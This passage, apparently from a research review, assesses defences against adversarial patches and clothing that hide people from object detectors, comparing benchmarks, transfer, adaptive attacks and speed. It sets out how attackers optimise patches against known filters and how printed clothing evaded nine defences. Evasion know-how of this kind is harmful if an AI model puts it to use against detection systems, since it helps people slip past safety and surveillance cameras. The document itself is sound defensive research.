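The evidence on whether adversarial patches transfer between detectors is mixed. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches made for YOLOv2 had no success on Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, and succeeded only 10.5 to 13.8% of the time on YOLOv3. Wu and colleagues found that patches made for YOLO models worked on Faster R-CNN, but patches made for Faster R-CNN did not work well on YOLO models. Yan and colleagues' 2026 attack transferred in both directions.

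Bayer and colleagues found that patches optimised on larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models did the most damage to other detectors, while those optimised on RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models did the least. Patches optimised on almost any other architecture even worked better against YOLO-NAS than those optimised on YOLO-NAS itself. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses would therefore do well to optimise on a large recent YOLO model, and a defence should at least catch patches of that kind.

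The patches furthest from the centre of the feature plot, which came from RT-DETR and one of the small YOLOv8 models, were also among the weakest. It would help defenders if unusual patches were generally weak, but this pattern is only suggestive because such plots preserve which patches are neighbours much better than long distances.

Some apparent transfer may come only from covering part of the picture. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches not optimised for detectors. These patches lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN and four YOLO models by 3.0 to 4.4 points. Adding natural noise to the images increased the drop to between 16 and 21 points, which the paper presents as evidence that the combined attack transfers. Without scores for plain patches or for noise alone, one can't tell how much of either drop comes from the pattern on the patch.

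### Nine defences on eleven detectors

The APDE benchmark is the broadest test of whether defences carry over. The table gives the mean person AP that Zheng and colleagues measured under hiding attacks. Of the nine defences, only SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard were trained on patches.

| Detector | None | NutNet | PAD | LGS | Jedi | Z-Mask | DIFFender | NAPGuard | Ad-YOLO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
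| YOLOv2 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 67.2 | 63.0 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 51.4 | 64.8 | 57.0 | 52.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.4 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 77.3 | 69.2 | 88.5 | 73.8 | 72.9 |
| YOLOv4 | 40.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 86.6 | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 46.0 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 72.5 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 83.9 | 70.6 | 64.9 |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 76.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
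| SSD | 16.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 50.8 | 65.5 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| CenterNet | 14.7 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 38.4 | 64.0 | 50.3 | 47.8 |
| RetinaNet | 25.8 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 59.3 | 51.0 | 53.5 | 76.4 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 28.9 | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.7 | 66.9 | 57.2 | 69.1 | 84.5 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 | 84.0 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 68.9 | 85.8 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
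| DDETR | 4.6 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 36.8 | 57.8 | 42.4 | 46.3 |

The defences appear to carry over very well. In 97 of the 99 combinations, the score is higher with the defence than without it. Both exceptions are on YOLOv7, where NutNet scored 63.66 and DIFFender 56.53, compared with 65.14 for the undefended detector.

How well a defence works still depends a lot on the detector. NutNet's scores range from 63.66 on YOLOv7 to 86.80 on Mask R-CNN, a spread of 23 points. PAD's spread is 20 points and Z-Mask's is 47. The scores vary partly because some detectors find fewer people even in clean images. YOLOv2 and SSD score only 82 and 81 without patches, so no defence could have brought them near 90. NutNet preserved 72% to 89% of the detector's clean score on ten detectors, but only 67% on YOLOv7.

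NutNet may have failed on YOLOv7 for two reasons. YOLOv7 resists patches better than the other detectors, so there was less damage to repair. Its performance also fell more than any other detector's when NutNet mistakenly masked parts of clean images. If NutNet makes similar mistakes on attacked images, they could cancel out whatever it gains by covering the patch.

The ranking of the defences also changes with the detector. NutNet scores highest on four detectors, PAD on two and NAPGuard on five. NAPGuard was trained on patches, so a defence evidently doesn't have to avoid patches in training to carry over between detectors. Working on the image alone is enough, as long as the attacker's patches resemble something the defence can recognise.

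#### A problem with the undefended scores

The gains in the table are probably too large, because the undefended scores seem too low. The undefended column averages 30.74. Elsewhere in the paper, Zheng and colleagues list average undefended scores for five of the eight attacks they ran on all eleven detectors, and these five average 51.9. Even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero, the average for all eight would be 32.4.

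The scores with a defence don't have this problem. NutNet averages 76.5 in both places, and SAC averages 60.9 in one and 61.0 in the other. Most likely, the undefended column leaves out some weaker attacks, such as the naturalistic ones, that the defended columns include. In that case, NutNet and DIFFender did even worse on YOLOv7 than the table shows, and the small gains for Z-Mask and Jedi on that detector might disappear.

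### AntiStyler on seven detectors

The supplement to *AntiStyler* reports tests on seven detectors with nine patches on INRIA-Person. The table shows the average change in AP for each kind of patch when AntiStyler runs.

| Detector | Clean images | Two T-SEA patches | Three printable patches | Four naturalistic patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +0.9 | +73.9 | +33.2 | +13.5 |
| DETR | −1.8 | +61.8 | +24.1 | +0.3 |
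| RT-DETR2 | −0.3 | +46.8 | +16.1 | +8.0 |
| SSD | −1.0 | +56.2 | +23.2 | +3.0 |
| YOLOv3 | +1.7 | +48.6 | +36.8 | +12.5 |
| YOLOv4 | −3.2 | +29.9 | +25.0 | +14.2 |
| YOLO11 | −3.0 | +4.3 | +10.7 | −1.7 |

AntiStyler raised AP in 56 of the 63 combinations of detector and patch, which the supplement describes as confirming that the defence is model-agnostic. But averaged over all nine patches, it gained only 3.8 points on YOLO11, compared with between 19 and 34 points on each of the other detectors. On three naturalistic patches it lowered YOLO11's AP, from 40.3 to 39.1, from 38.1 to 35.2 and from 36.0 to 33.3. AntiStyler's designers had used two of those three patches to choose its settings, so unfamiliar patches can't fully explain the weak results on YOLO11.

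The patches also left room for a defence to help YOLO11, whose score fell from 85.4 on clean images to between 30 and 58. The patches came from earlier papers, and all seven detectors probably faced the same ones. One naturalistic patch left YOLOv4 with an AP of 4.6 and every other detector with 40 or more, as one would expect if they all faced a patch made for YOLOv4. If the patches were the same, AntiStyler's edited images were too, and Faster R-CNN gained 20 points from images that did not help YOLO11.

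YOLO11 may be worse at recognising people with part of the chest covered, or it may react more strongly to whatever AntiStyler leaves of the patch. Running the same test with plain grey patches would help distinguish these explanations.

The size of the gains under T-SEA also calls for some caution. With AntiStyler running, SSD scored 79.4 under one T-SEA patch but only 56.7 on clean images. A patch should not make people that much easier to find, so the clean and T-SEA scores probably come from different test set-ups.

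Defences can also work on newer detectors. AntiStyler did reasonably well on RT-DETR2, a recent transformer. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that its defence raised the AP of RF-DETR, another modern transformer detector, from 72.74 to 89.24 under AdvPatch. That is one attack on one detector, but it suggests that YOLO11's poor result has more to do with the detector itself than with its age.

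### Removing the patch does not bring back the object

Even after a defence paints the patch grey, the patch still covers part of the object, which may itself impair detection. The third part of the argument leaves this out because it rests on the assumption that the pattern on the patch causes all the harm.

Pathak and colleagues measured the two effects separately with drone photographs of cars, vans, buses and trucks. They trained seven detectors small enough for a drone to carry and made adversarial patches for each. In the tests, every vehicle had a patch covering 20% of its box. They then replaced the adversarial patches with plain grey ones of the same size, placed and rotated in the same way.

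| Detector | AP, clean | AP, grey patch | AP, adversarial patch | ASR, grey patch | ASR, adversarial patch | Difference in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 57 | 20 | 4 | 63% | 92% | 29 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 backbone | 54 | 24 | 10 | 54% | 84% | 30 |
| RetinaNet, DenseNet-121 backbone | 59 | 26 | 7 | 54% | 90% | 36 |
| EfficientDet-D3 | 60 | 33 | 16 | 46% | 76% | 30 |
| EfficientDet-Lite4 | 61 | 32 | 20 | 48% | 72% | 24 |
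| YOLOv5-Small | 58 | 29 | 20 | 51% | 85% | 34 |
| YOLOv5-Medium | 61 | 30 | 11 | 53% | 88% | 35 |

A defence that located every patch perfectly and painted it grey would reduce the average attack success rate from 84% to 53%. No defence that only paints patches grey could do better than this 31-point reduction. The same defence would reduce the rate by 24 points for EfficientDet-Lite4 and 36 for one of the RetinaNets, so the limit also depends on the detector.

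The limit on what grey masking can recover is even lower when measured by AP. The seven detectors average an AP of 58.6 on clean images, 27.7 with grey patches and 12.6 with adversarial patches. Masking every adversarial patch perfectly with grey would therefore recover about 15 of the 46 points lost, or a third.

#### Why drones are a hard case

Covering a fifth of an object can do less harm than this. In the grey-square test by Lin and colleagues, a patch with sides 0.3 times the diagonal of a person's box covers about a fifth of the person if the box is twice as high as it is wide. At that size, YOLOv2 scored 84.7 on clean images, 67.2 with grey squares and 6.6 with adversarial patches, so masking the patches perfectly with grey would recover 78% of the loss.

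The drone photographs are probably harder because the vehicles look so small from above. A person photographed from nearby still has a visible head and legs when partly covered, while a distant car may show few recognisable details even before it is covered. Grey patches did the least harm to the detection of cars, which are by far the most common vehicles in the training photographs. A detector may therefore cope better with a covered object if it has seen many examples of that kind.

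For people, the share of the loss that grey masking could regain falls quickly as the patch grows. On YOLOv2, the limit was 91% for a patch with a side 0.2 times the diagonal, and 38% at 0.4 times. A defence tested only on small patches will therefore seem to carry over better than one tested on large patches, even if both find every patch.

#### Painting the object back

A defence can overcome the limit by redrawing what the patch covers. Pathak and colleagues trained a filter on ordinary textures to do this. It reduced the success rate of adversarial patches to 59%. It also reduced that of grey patches by about 13% and that of random patterns by about 21%, relative to their rates without a defence. A grey patch has no adversarial pattern to remove, so the filter must have restored some of the hidden detail.

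Still, 59% is worse than the 53% that perfect grey masking would achieve. The filter left some of the adversarial effect in place, and this outweighed the benefit of redrawing. Pathak and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to find patches and mask them, again using textures. They judged detector-agnostic masking insufficient by itself. Their test doesn't rule out a better patch finder getting closer to 53%, but a defence would need to redraw the vehicles to get much below that.

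The colour of the mask also matters. NutNet normally uses a middle grey, but Bayer and colleagues found that all 28 of their detectors seemed to be sensitive to patches of that shade. They suspect that this is a side effect of training, where middle grey often fills the borders of images and the gaps between them. Zheng and colleagues found that black masks worked better than grey ones, and that filling the area with generated content helped some defences but not others. The differences were fairly small, so a better colour would not solve the problem of covered objects.

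### Appearing attacks are easier to carry over

When a patch makes a detector report an object that isn't there, the defence only has to spoil the patch's pattern, because there is no missing object to recover. The argument that defences carry over between detectors then depends only on its first two parts, and the results are much more even.

Lin and colleagues made two appearing patches on YOLOv2, one for a stop sign and one for a person, and tried them on other detectors. Without a defence, the stop-sign patch had an AP between 71 and 92 on the five detectors that could report stop signs. The person patch had an AP between 77 and 97 on five detectors and 28 on Faster R-CNN. NutNet reduced all of these to 8.1 or less. In a separate test by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet and PAD each reduced the AP of a person patch to zero on all six detectors.

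Other online defences were less reliable. Z-Mask and DIFFender both helped on YOLOv2, where they reduced the AP of the patch in that test from 35.4 to under 7. On SSD, however, they made the patch more effective, raising its AP from 3.0 to 12.0 with Z-Mask and 12.6 with DIFFender. Testing them only on YOLOv2 would not have revealed this.

### Is retraining any worse?

Online defences carry over more easily than retraining does, because an operator who replaces a retrained detector has to retrain the new one too, which takes up to two days with PBCAT.

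Online defences don't necessarily protect a new detector better than retraining it would. A retraining method can be reused on a new detector even though the retrained weights can't. PBCAT improved all three detectors that Li and colleagues retrained, and KDAT improved both Faster R-CNN and DETR. Their gains varied between detectors, but so do those of the online defences NutNet and AntiStyler.

A proper comparison of online and offline defences would run both on many detectors, but the available comparisons are much smaller. Lin and colleagues retrained only YOLOv3. After training on patches, its AP under AdvPatch was 24.5, compared with 20.6 without a defence and 83.7 with NutNet. However, this was a weak version of retraining, because the training patches were of a kind that sits in the corner of the image, whereas AdvPatch sits on the person. The retrained detector also lost 25 points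 on clean images, so the training itself may have gone badly.

KDAT, a stronger retrained detector, did much better in *AntiStyler*'s tests on COCO, which cover two detectors. Averaged over three attacks, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 33.0 with KDAT, 36.3 with AntiStyler and 28.0 with NutNet. For DETR, the figures were 40.4, 41.9 and 40.8. KDAT clearly beat NutNet on Faster R-CNN and came close to both online defences on DETR. Two detectors are too few to show whether online defences or retraining carries over better. The APDE benchmark can't show this either, because its only defence based on a retrained detector is Ad-YOLO, which it uses to make masks for other detectors.

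A larger comparison would be feasible, since retraining ten detectors with PBCAT would take roughly 18 days on eight graphics cards if each took about as long as the first three. Researchers could then attack every retrained detector with new patches, test the online defences on the original ten, and use plain patches to measure how much of the remaining loss comes from covered objects.

Until somebody does this, the evidence supports a modest version of the claim. An operator can install an image-only defence on a new detector without retraining anything. A defence that already copes with one kind of patch will usually help against that kind on the new detector too, provided enough of the object remains visible. The operator has to measure how much it helps on that detector, both with and without patches. NutNet has the best average score in the benchmark, but on YOLOv7 it did worse than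 PAD, NAPGuard and no defence at all.

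## Attackers who know the defence

NutNet got its high scores in the APDE benchmark against patches computed to fool the detector alone. An adaptive attacker also knows about NutNet and looks for a patch that gets past it and still hides the person from the detector.

Suppose a detector reports people who score above 0.5, and a filter in front of it blanks out anything with many sharp edges. The attacker can choose from three patches (the numbers are made up):

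| Patch | Person's score without the filter | Does the filter remove the patch? | Person's score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged noise | 0.05 | Yes | 0.85 |
| Smooth blotches | 0.30 | No | 0.30 |
| Picture of a dog | 0.70 | No | 0.70 |

An attacker who considers only the detector picks a patch of jagged noise, which the filter blocks, so a test with that patch would make the filter look excellent. An attacker who knows about the filter picks a patch of smooth blotches, which does less damage to an undefended detector but gets through the filter and still does enough damage for the attack to succeed.

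### The combined objective

An adaptive attacker adds the defence to the objective used against the detector $f$ alone:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,r}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(D_r(x')),\,y\big)+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_D(x')\big],\qquad x'=A(x,\delta,t)$$

- $x'$ is the image with the patch in it.
- $D_r$ is the defence, which passes an edited image to the detector. If the defence makes random choices, $r$ stands for them.
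- $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the detector fails in the way the attacker wants, as before.
- $\mathcal{L}_D$ is low when the defence doesn't react to the patch, and $\mu$ sets how much this matters.

If a defence only raises alarms, $D_r$ returns the image unchanged, and the attacker relies on the second term to avoid the alarm. A retrained detector has no separate $D_r$ or $\mathcal{L}_D$, so the attacker faces the same problem as with an undefended detector, but with different weights in $f$.

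Attackers usually solve such problems with gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Many defences interrupt the gradients. For example, if a filter blanks out every block that scores above a threshold, a small change to the patch usually leaves the same blocks blank, so the gradient through that step is zero. The search then stalls, but a better-designed attack may still find a patch that beats the defence. Researchers say that such a defence hides or obfuscates its gradients.

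### Two early filters

Chiang and colleagues, who introduced certified training against patches in 2020, began by attacking the two input-cleaning defences they knew of, LGS and digital watermarking. Digital watermarking measures how strongly a classifier's loss responds to each pixel and blanks out areas where many pixels have a strong effect. The table shows how often image classifiers with these defences were still correct under attack.

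| Defence | Attacker | Patch 42 pixels wide | 52 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Includes the defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Includes the defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, but including the defence in the optimisation was still enough to defeat both.

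LGS's designers had claimed that it withstood a standard technique for getting around hidden gradients, in which the attacker replaces the step that hides them with a simpler one when computing gradients. Chiang and colleagues used this technique against digital watermarking but didn't need it against LGS. The thresholds in LGS interrupt the gradients, but its smoothing step let through enough information for an ordinary attack to work, so the earlier claim of robustness had depended on the choice of attack.

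These tests were on classifiers, and newer defences work differently. They are still relevant to detectors because LGS remains a common point of comparison.

### Adaptive tests in the APDE benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested each empirical defence in their benchmark against an adaptive attack designed for it. For SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they repeated the attacks from the defences' original papers, and they devised new attacks for the other four. The table also lists each defence's average AP under ordinary hiding attacks, which do not take the defence into account.

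| Defence | AP under ordinary attacks | How the adaptive attack worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60.9 | As in the SAC paper | Easily bypassed |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | Added the defence's output to the loss | Vulnerable |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | Added the defence's output to the loss | Vulnerable |
| LGS | 71.6 | Rewarded smoother patches | Bypassed more easily than Z-Mask or Jedi |
| PAD | 76.1 | Kept the patch consistent with its surroundings | Largely unaffected |
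| NutNet | 76.5 | As in the NutNet paper | Suffered more than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | As in the DIFFender paper | Suffered less than NutNet |
| Z-Mask | 56.7 | As in the Z-Mask paper | Relatively robust |
| Jedi | 58.9 | As in the Jedi paper | Relatively robust |

Zheng and colleagues published the adaptive scores as a bar chart without exact values, so the comparison is mainly useful for ranking the defences.

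SAC failed on the benchmark against an attack from its own designers, although it had held up well in their adaptive test on COCO. The benchmark puts a patch on every person and scores only people, which may explain some of the difference. Passing an adaptive test in one setting therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence will pass a similar test in another.

### Does randomness protect, or does it hide gradients?

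Zheng and colleagues conclude that a defence resists adaptive attacks better if it uses a complex or random model, or if it looks for a trait that all effective patches share. They apply the first explanation to PAD and DIFFender and the second to Z-Mask and Jedi.

Complexity and randomness can make an effective patch hard to find without making it impossible. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so DIFFender may treat the same image differently each time, and a gradient from one run can mislead the attacker about the next. But the attacker already averages over random rotations and lighting, and can average over the defence's random choices in the same way. This averaging slows the attack, but the defence's randomness doesn't remove patches that work on average.

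One could test this by fixing DIFFender's random numbers and repeating the attack. If DIFFender held up just as well, randomness would not explain its robustness, and a more likely reason would be that gradients are hard to compute through a diffusion model. One could also average over more and more runs until the attack stopped improving.

DIFFender and NutNet are also hard to compare because they faced different attacks, and because DIFFender scored about 20 points lower than NutNet under ordinary patches, which left its score less room to fall. DIFFender's smaller drop doesn't mean that it protects people better once the attacker adapts.

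#### PAD

PAD faced only an indirect attack. Zheng and colleagues report that gradients cannot be traced through its segmentation model, SAM, so they made patches that matched their surroundings in content and image quality, the two properties PAD checks. This tests PAD's assumptions, but the attacker never optimised against PAD's output.

Making a patch match its surroundings may also weaken it. PAD's high score against matched patches would mean very little if those patches did little harm to an undefended detector. Testing them on such a detector would show whether they are still effective. If they are, PAD must have caught them despite the match, and its score would be much better evidence.

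#### Traits that all patches share

The argument for Z-Mask and Jedi is stronger in principle, because it rests on properties of the patches, not on the attacker's search. Jedi detects patches by their high entropy, and Z-Mask by the unusually strong activations they cause inside the network. If a patch needs these properties to work, suppressing them weakens it, however good the attacker's search is. Naturalistic patches fit this pattern, since they look more ordinary and do less damage.

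Zheng and colleagues say that LGS fails because only some patches have abrupt pixel changes. Jedi's entropy measure also responds mainly to such changes, so it is hard to see why high entropy should be common to all patches when abrupt changes are not.

The results fit the benchmark's explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the surviving defences faced weaker attacks. Zheng and colleagues designed the attack on LGS themselves, to do as much damage as possible. For Jedi, Z-Mask and DIFFender, they reused attacks from people who wanted their own defence to succeed. Of the four defences for which Zheng and colleagues devised an attack, only PAD held up, and it was the one whose gradients they couldn't use.

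#### DisPatch

DisPatch raises the same question. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector's weights and the defence but can't tamper with either, and they report strong robustness against adaptive attacks. Gradients are less useful to an attacker here because DisPatch's diffusion model is random and its k-means step classifies everything as either suspect or clean.

DisPatch may also resist these attackers for a sounder reason. To get past it, a patch must either be predictable enough for the diffusion model to redraw faithfully or still fool the detector after being redrawn. Either requirement limits attackers, whatever search method they use.

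An attack that needs no gradients would help separate the two explanations. It uses only the outputs, so it has less information than a white-box attack and should do worse. If it did better, the white-box attack must have been faulty, and the defence's score against that white-box attack would be misleading.

### Randomised canaries

The canary and woodpecker defence uses randomness differently. For each image, the defender randomly picks one of several prepared defensive patches and a place to put it. *Fight Fire with Fire* compares this to a security technique that shuffles a program's memory addresses so that an attacker can't rely on where things are.

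The researchers made separate adaptive patches for 488 images, with YOLOv8 as the detector. Against the canary, the attacker aimed to hide the person while keeping the canary visible, and against the woodpecker, to keep the person hidden with the woodpecker in the image. The attacker knew every defensive patch and optimised against all of them together. The universal defensive frame (UDF), the fixed border of pixels, served as a comparison.

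| Defence | Possible patterns | Images on which the attack succeeded | Attack time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDF | 1 | 357 (73%) | 13 minutes |
| One canary, always on the left | 1 | 338 (69%) | 47 minutes |
| One woodpecker, always on the left | 1 | 228 (47%) | 41 minutes |
| One of three canaries, left or right | 6 | 0 | 111 minutes |
| A woodpecker, left or right | 2 | 0 | 53 minutes |

The fixed versions are good at catching attackers who don't know about them, but they did badly against attackers who do. With even a little randomness, the attack failed on every image. It also failed on all 200 images in another test with adaptive naturalistic patches, a kind that the defender had not used to make the canaries and woodpeckers.

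The gradient-hiding objection is weaker here than for DIFFender. The defence pastes an ordinary picture, the canary, into the image and runs the ordinary detector, so the attacker can compute useful gradients for each canary. The attack also plausibly fails because the patch must make the detector miss a person but still detect whichever canary appears beside that person.

Still, zero successes in 488 attempts is less conclusive than it looks. *Fight Fire with Fire* stresses that attacking the randomised canaries took more than 37 days, but that is under two hours per image, less than Bayer and colleagues spent on one ordinary patch. An attacker targeting one particular camera could spend much longer.

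*Fight Fire with Fire* also argues that a patch must beat every pattern to evade the defence completely, but an attacker may not need complete evasion. A patch that beats only the woodpecker on the left will get past the two-pattern version whenever the defence chooses the left, which is half the time. This is a serious weakness if the system checks only one photograph. On video, the defence can choose again for every frame, and if the choices are independent, the patch has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten frames without an alarm.

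An attacker could instead try to avoid triggering the defence. A patch that pushed the person's score below 0.05 would leave no suppressed boxes, so the defence would never insert a canary. In a test on 40 images, the researchers enlarged the patch until this worked, which increased its average size from 22% of the person's area to 105%. *Fight Fire with Fire* calls patches this large impractical. That is true of a sheet of cardboard, but clothes can cover most of a person without looking out of place.

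### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* that most defences had been tested only against small patches. They first tested Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which limits how large the feature vectors inside a detector can become. FNC makes no assumption about patch size, so one might expect it to work against large ones.

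With a patch side of 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box, Faster R-CNN with FNC kept an AP of at least 53, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. Patches made for the FNC version did more damage as their size increased, and at 0.3 times the diagonal, FNC no longer gave any clear benefit. A test using only patches made for the undefended detector would have missed this, because the FNC version's AP stayed above 60 even as those patches grew.

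#### How they made the clothes

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the patch with a pattern covering a shirt and trousers. They optimised the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a person, seen from many angles against different backgrounds. They tested nine defences:

- adversarial training on faint noise over the whole image, apparently the same method as AdvOD;
- FNC and APE, which limit unusual features inside the detector;
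- LGS, Jedi and IDBD, which look for strong pixel changes or high entropy (IDBD combines the two);
- SAC and NAPGuard, which learn to find patches;
- UDF, the defensive frame.

In simulation, every defence failed on both detectors, with AP no higher than 6.0 on Faster R-CNN and 6.7 on the one-stage FCOS. The undefended Faster R-CNN still had an AP of 88.5 when the clothes had a random pattern, so the optimised pattern caused the harm, not unusual clothing.

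For the physical test, the researchers printed several patterns and sewed them into clothes. Two people wore each set and turned in a circle in front of a camera, and Faster R-CNN processed the video. An attack succeeded on a frame if the detector reported no person box with both a confidence and an IoU above 0.5. The table shows the attack success rate for three sets of clothes. The researchers optimised the last set against three detectors at once: one undefended, one with adversarial training and one with FNC.

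| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| APE | 92.2% | 65.6% | 94.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 71.1% | 81.3% |
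| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

The set made for all three detectors had a success rate of at least 64.8% against every defence. From the front, the wearer went undetected more than 80% of the time with any of the defences running. The defences did best from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern.

#### What the clothes did to each defence

The optimisation included only adversarial training and FNC. The other seven defences failed against a pattern not adapted to them, so an adaptive attack on them might do even better.

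In the first column, LGS, IDBD and adversarial training all gave useful protection against clothes made for the undefended detector. LGS failed against clothes made for the adversarially trained detector, even though the attacker had ignored LGS. Patterns that fool an adversarially trained detector may have fewer of the sharp edges that LGS detects.

SAC and NAPGuard have the same success rates as the undefended detector in all three columns, so they seem not to have changed the outcome on any frame. Both learned to find patches, which are compact blocks with a clear border, and a patterned shirt and trousers look quite different. Li and colleagues similarly complain that most defences deal only with patches, the simplest kind of real-world attack.

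All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames of the two people. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish 5% from 77%, but not to rank Jedi and LGS with confidence. The physical test used only one detector, and the study did not include PAD, NutNet, DisPatch or the randomised canaries.

PBCAT is the obvious candidate to do better, because it resisted adversarial textures better than earlier defences in Li and colleagues' tests. But Zhang and colleagues' clothes may be harder to resist than those PBCAT has faced, because they dropped AdvCaT's requirement that the pattern look like camouflage. Faster R-CNN trained only on faint noise had an AP of 39.6 under AdvCaT and 6.0 under the new pattern. If both figures come from the same detector, PBCAT's score could also fall sharply.

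### How filters and retrained detectors fail

An attacker facing a filter has to fool both the filter and the detector. This restricts the choice of patches, but a patch that the filter misses has its full effect on the detector. SAC and NAPGuard failed in this way against adversarial clothes.

The filter also creates a new vulnerability. If it blanks out enough of a person, the detector will miss them even if the pattern on their clothes would not fool the detector by itself. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, clothes with a random pattern, not designed to fool anything, lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 88.5 to 48.5 when SAC was running. An attacker could presumably lower it further with a pattern designed to trigger the filter.

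If the defender retrains the detector, the attacker can repeat the original search on the new weights. The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 5.5% of frames when the clothes were designed to fool the ordinary detector, and in 76.6% when they were designed to fool the adversarially trained one. Bayer and colleagues retrained YOLOv10 repeatedly and found that new patches kept working.

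Retraining a detector can make it harder for attackers to find a new patch, though sometimes only slightly. Attacks on KDAT need 8 to 10% more steps, which Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues present as an advantage, but this would add only about 20 minutes for a patch that takes 3.5 hours to compute. PBCAT offers much more protection. It roughly doubled Faster R-CNN's AP even under patches optimised on the retrained weights.

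Such scores are easier to trust for retrained detectors than for filters. A retrained detector is still an ordinary network, so the usual gradient attack can be used on it without modification. A filter with thresholds or random steps needs an attack designed for it, and if that attack fails, the filter may be robust or the attack may just be poorly designed. Certified defences avoid this problem because their proofs cover every attacker within stated limits on the size and number of patches.

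Keeping the defence secret helps only partly. Clothes made for one defended detector often worked less well on others, so a wrong guess about the defence can weaken the attack. The set made for three detectors avoided most of this loss. Compared with clothes made for a single detector, it was just as effective against the undefended detector and about 12 percentage points less effective against the adversarially trained one. An operator can replace a filter more easily than a retrained detector. Replacing the filter could force the attacker to start again, but only if the new filter fails on different patterns from the old one.

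## Processing time, clean images and printed patches

An online defence has to process every camera image, although most contain no patch. It therefore causes delay and wrongly masks some objects even if nobody ever attacks. In a real attack, the patch is a printed sheet under whatever light there is, whereas most of the scores so far come from patches pasted into image files.

### Frames per second

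The supplement to *AntiStyler* gives processing times for ten defences with Faster R-CNN. In the table, the frame rate is 1,000 divided by the time in milliseconds, and the last column shows how far a car at 50 km/h travels while the system processes one image.

| Defence | Time per image | Frames per second | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, KDAT or Grad-Defense | 43 ms | 23 | 0.6 m |
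| NutNet | 45 ms | 22 | 0.6 m |
| SAC | 78 ms | 13 | 1.1 m |
| AntiStyler | 93 ms | 11 | 1.3 m |
| NAPGuard | 385 ms | 2.6 | 5.3 m |
| LGS | 714 ms | 1.4 | 9.9 m |
| ObjectSeeker | 4.2 s | 0.24 | 58 m |
| DIFFender | 7.6 s | 0.13 | 106 m |
| PAD | 55 s | 0.02 | 765 m |

Video usually runs at 25 or 30 frames per second, so even the undefended detector can't quite keep up. NutNet hardly slows it down. With SAC, the system could check every second frame of a 25-frame-per-second feed, and with AntiStyler every third, which is plenty for people walking past a camera. NAPGuard and LGS might be fast enough to monitor a corridor, but not for use in a car. The remaining three are too slow for a live feed on this hardware, and PAD would need 57 days to process one hour of video.

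AntiStyler adds 50 ms to Faster R-CNN and 46 ms to DETR, so its delay is nearly fixed. With a detector that needs only 10 ms, it would account for most of the processing time. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on 120 masked images as well as the original, so a faster detector reduces its processing time. It took about 100 times as long as either undefended detector. If that ratio held, ObjectSeeker would take about half a second with a 5 ms detector.

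In the APDE benchmark, Zheng and colleagues also found PAD and DIFFender slowest, at about 30 and 12 seconds per image. Jedi, which is not in the table, took 3.4 seconds. SAC took 44 ms and NutNet 71 ms, the reverse of their order in the table, so small differences between defences probably depend on the hardware and code.

The measured speed of LGS varies widely. Lin and colleagues measured an overhead of only 5.5%, less than the 8.6% for their own NutNet, but LGS took 832 ms in the benchmark and made Faster R-CNN more than 16 times slower in the table above. The calculation in LGS is simple, so the slow versions may run on the CPU instead of the GPU. If so, a better implementation would make LGS usable on video.

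Repairing the image also takes time. Lin and colleagues filled the areas NutNet masked with generated content, which raised AP by about four points but slowed YOLOv2 from around 41 frames per second to under 18. In the same test, YOLOv2 ran slightly faster with NutNet than without it, so differences of 10% in these timings mean little.

### PatchBlock on small devices

A drone or a street camera has a much weaker computer than a research laboratory. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, designed an online defence for such devices that runs on the processor and leaves the graphics chip free for the detector. It works in three steps:

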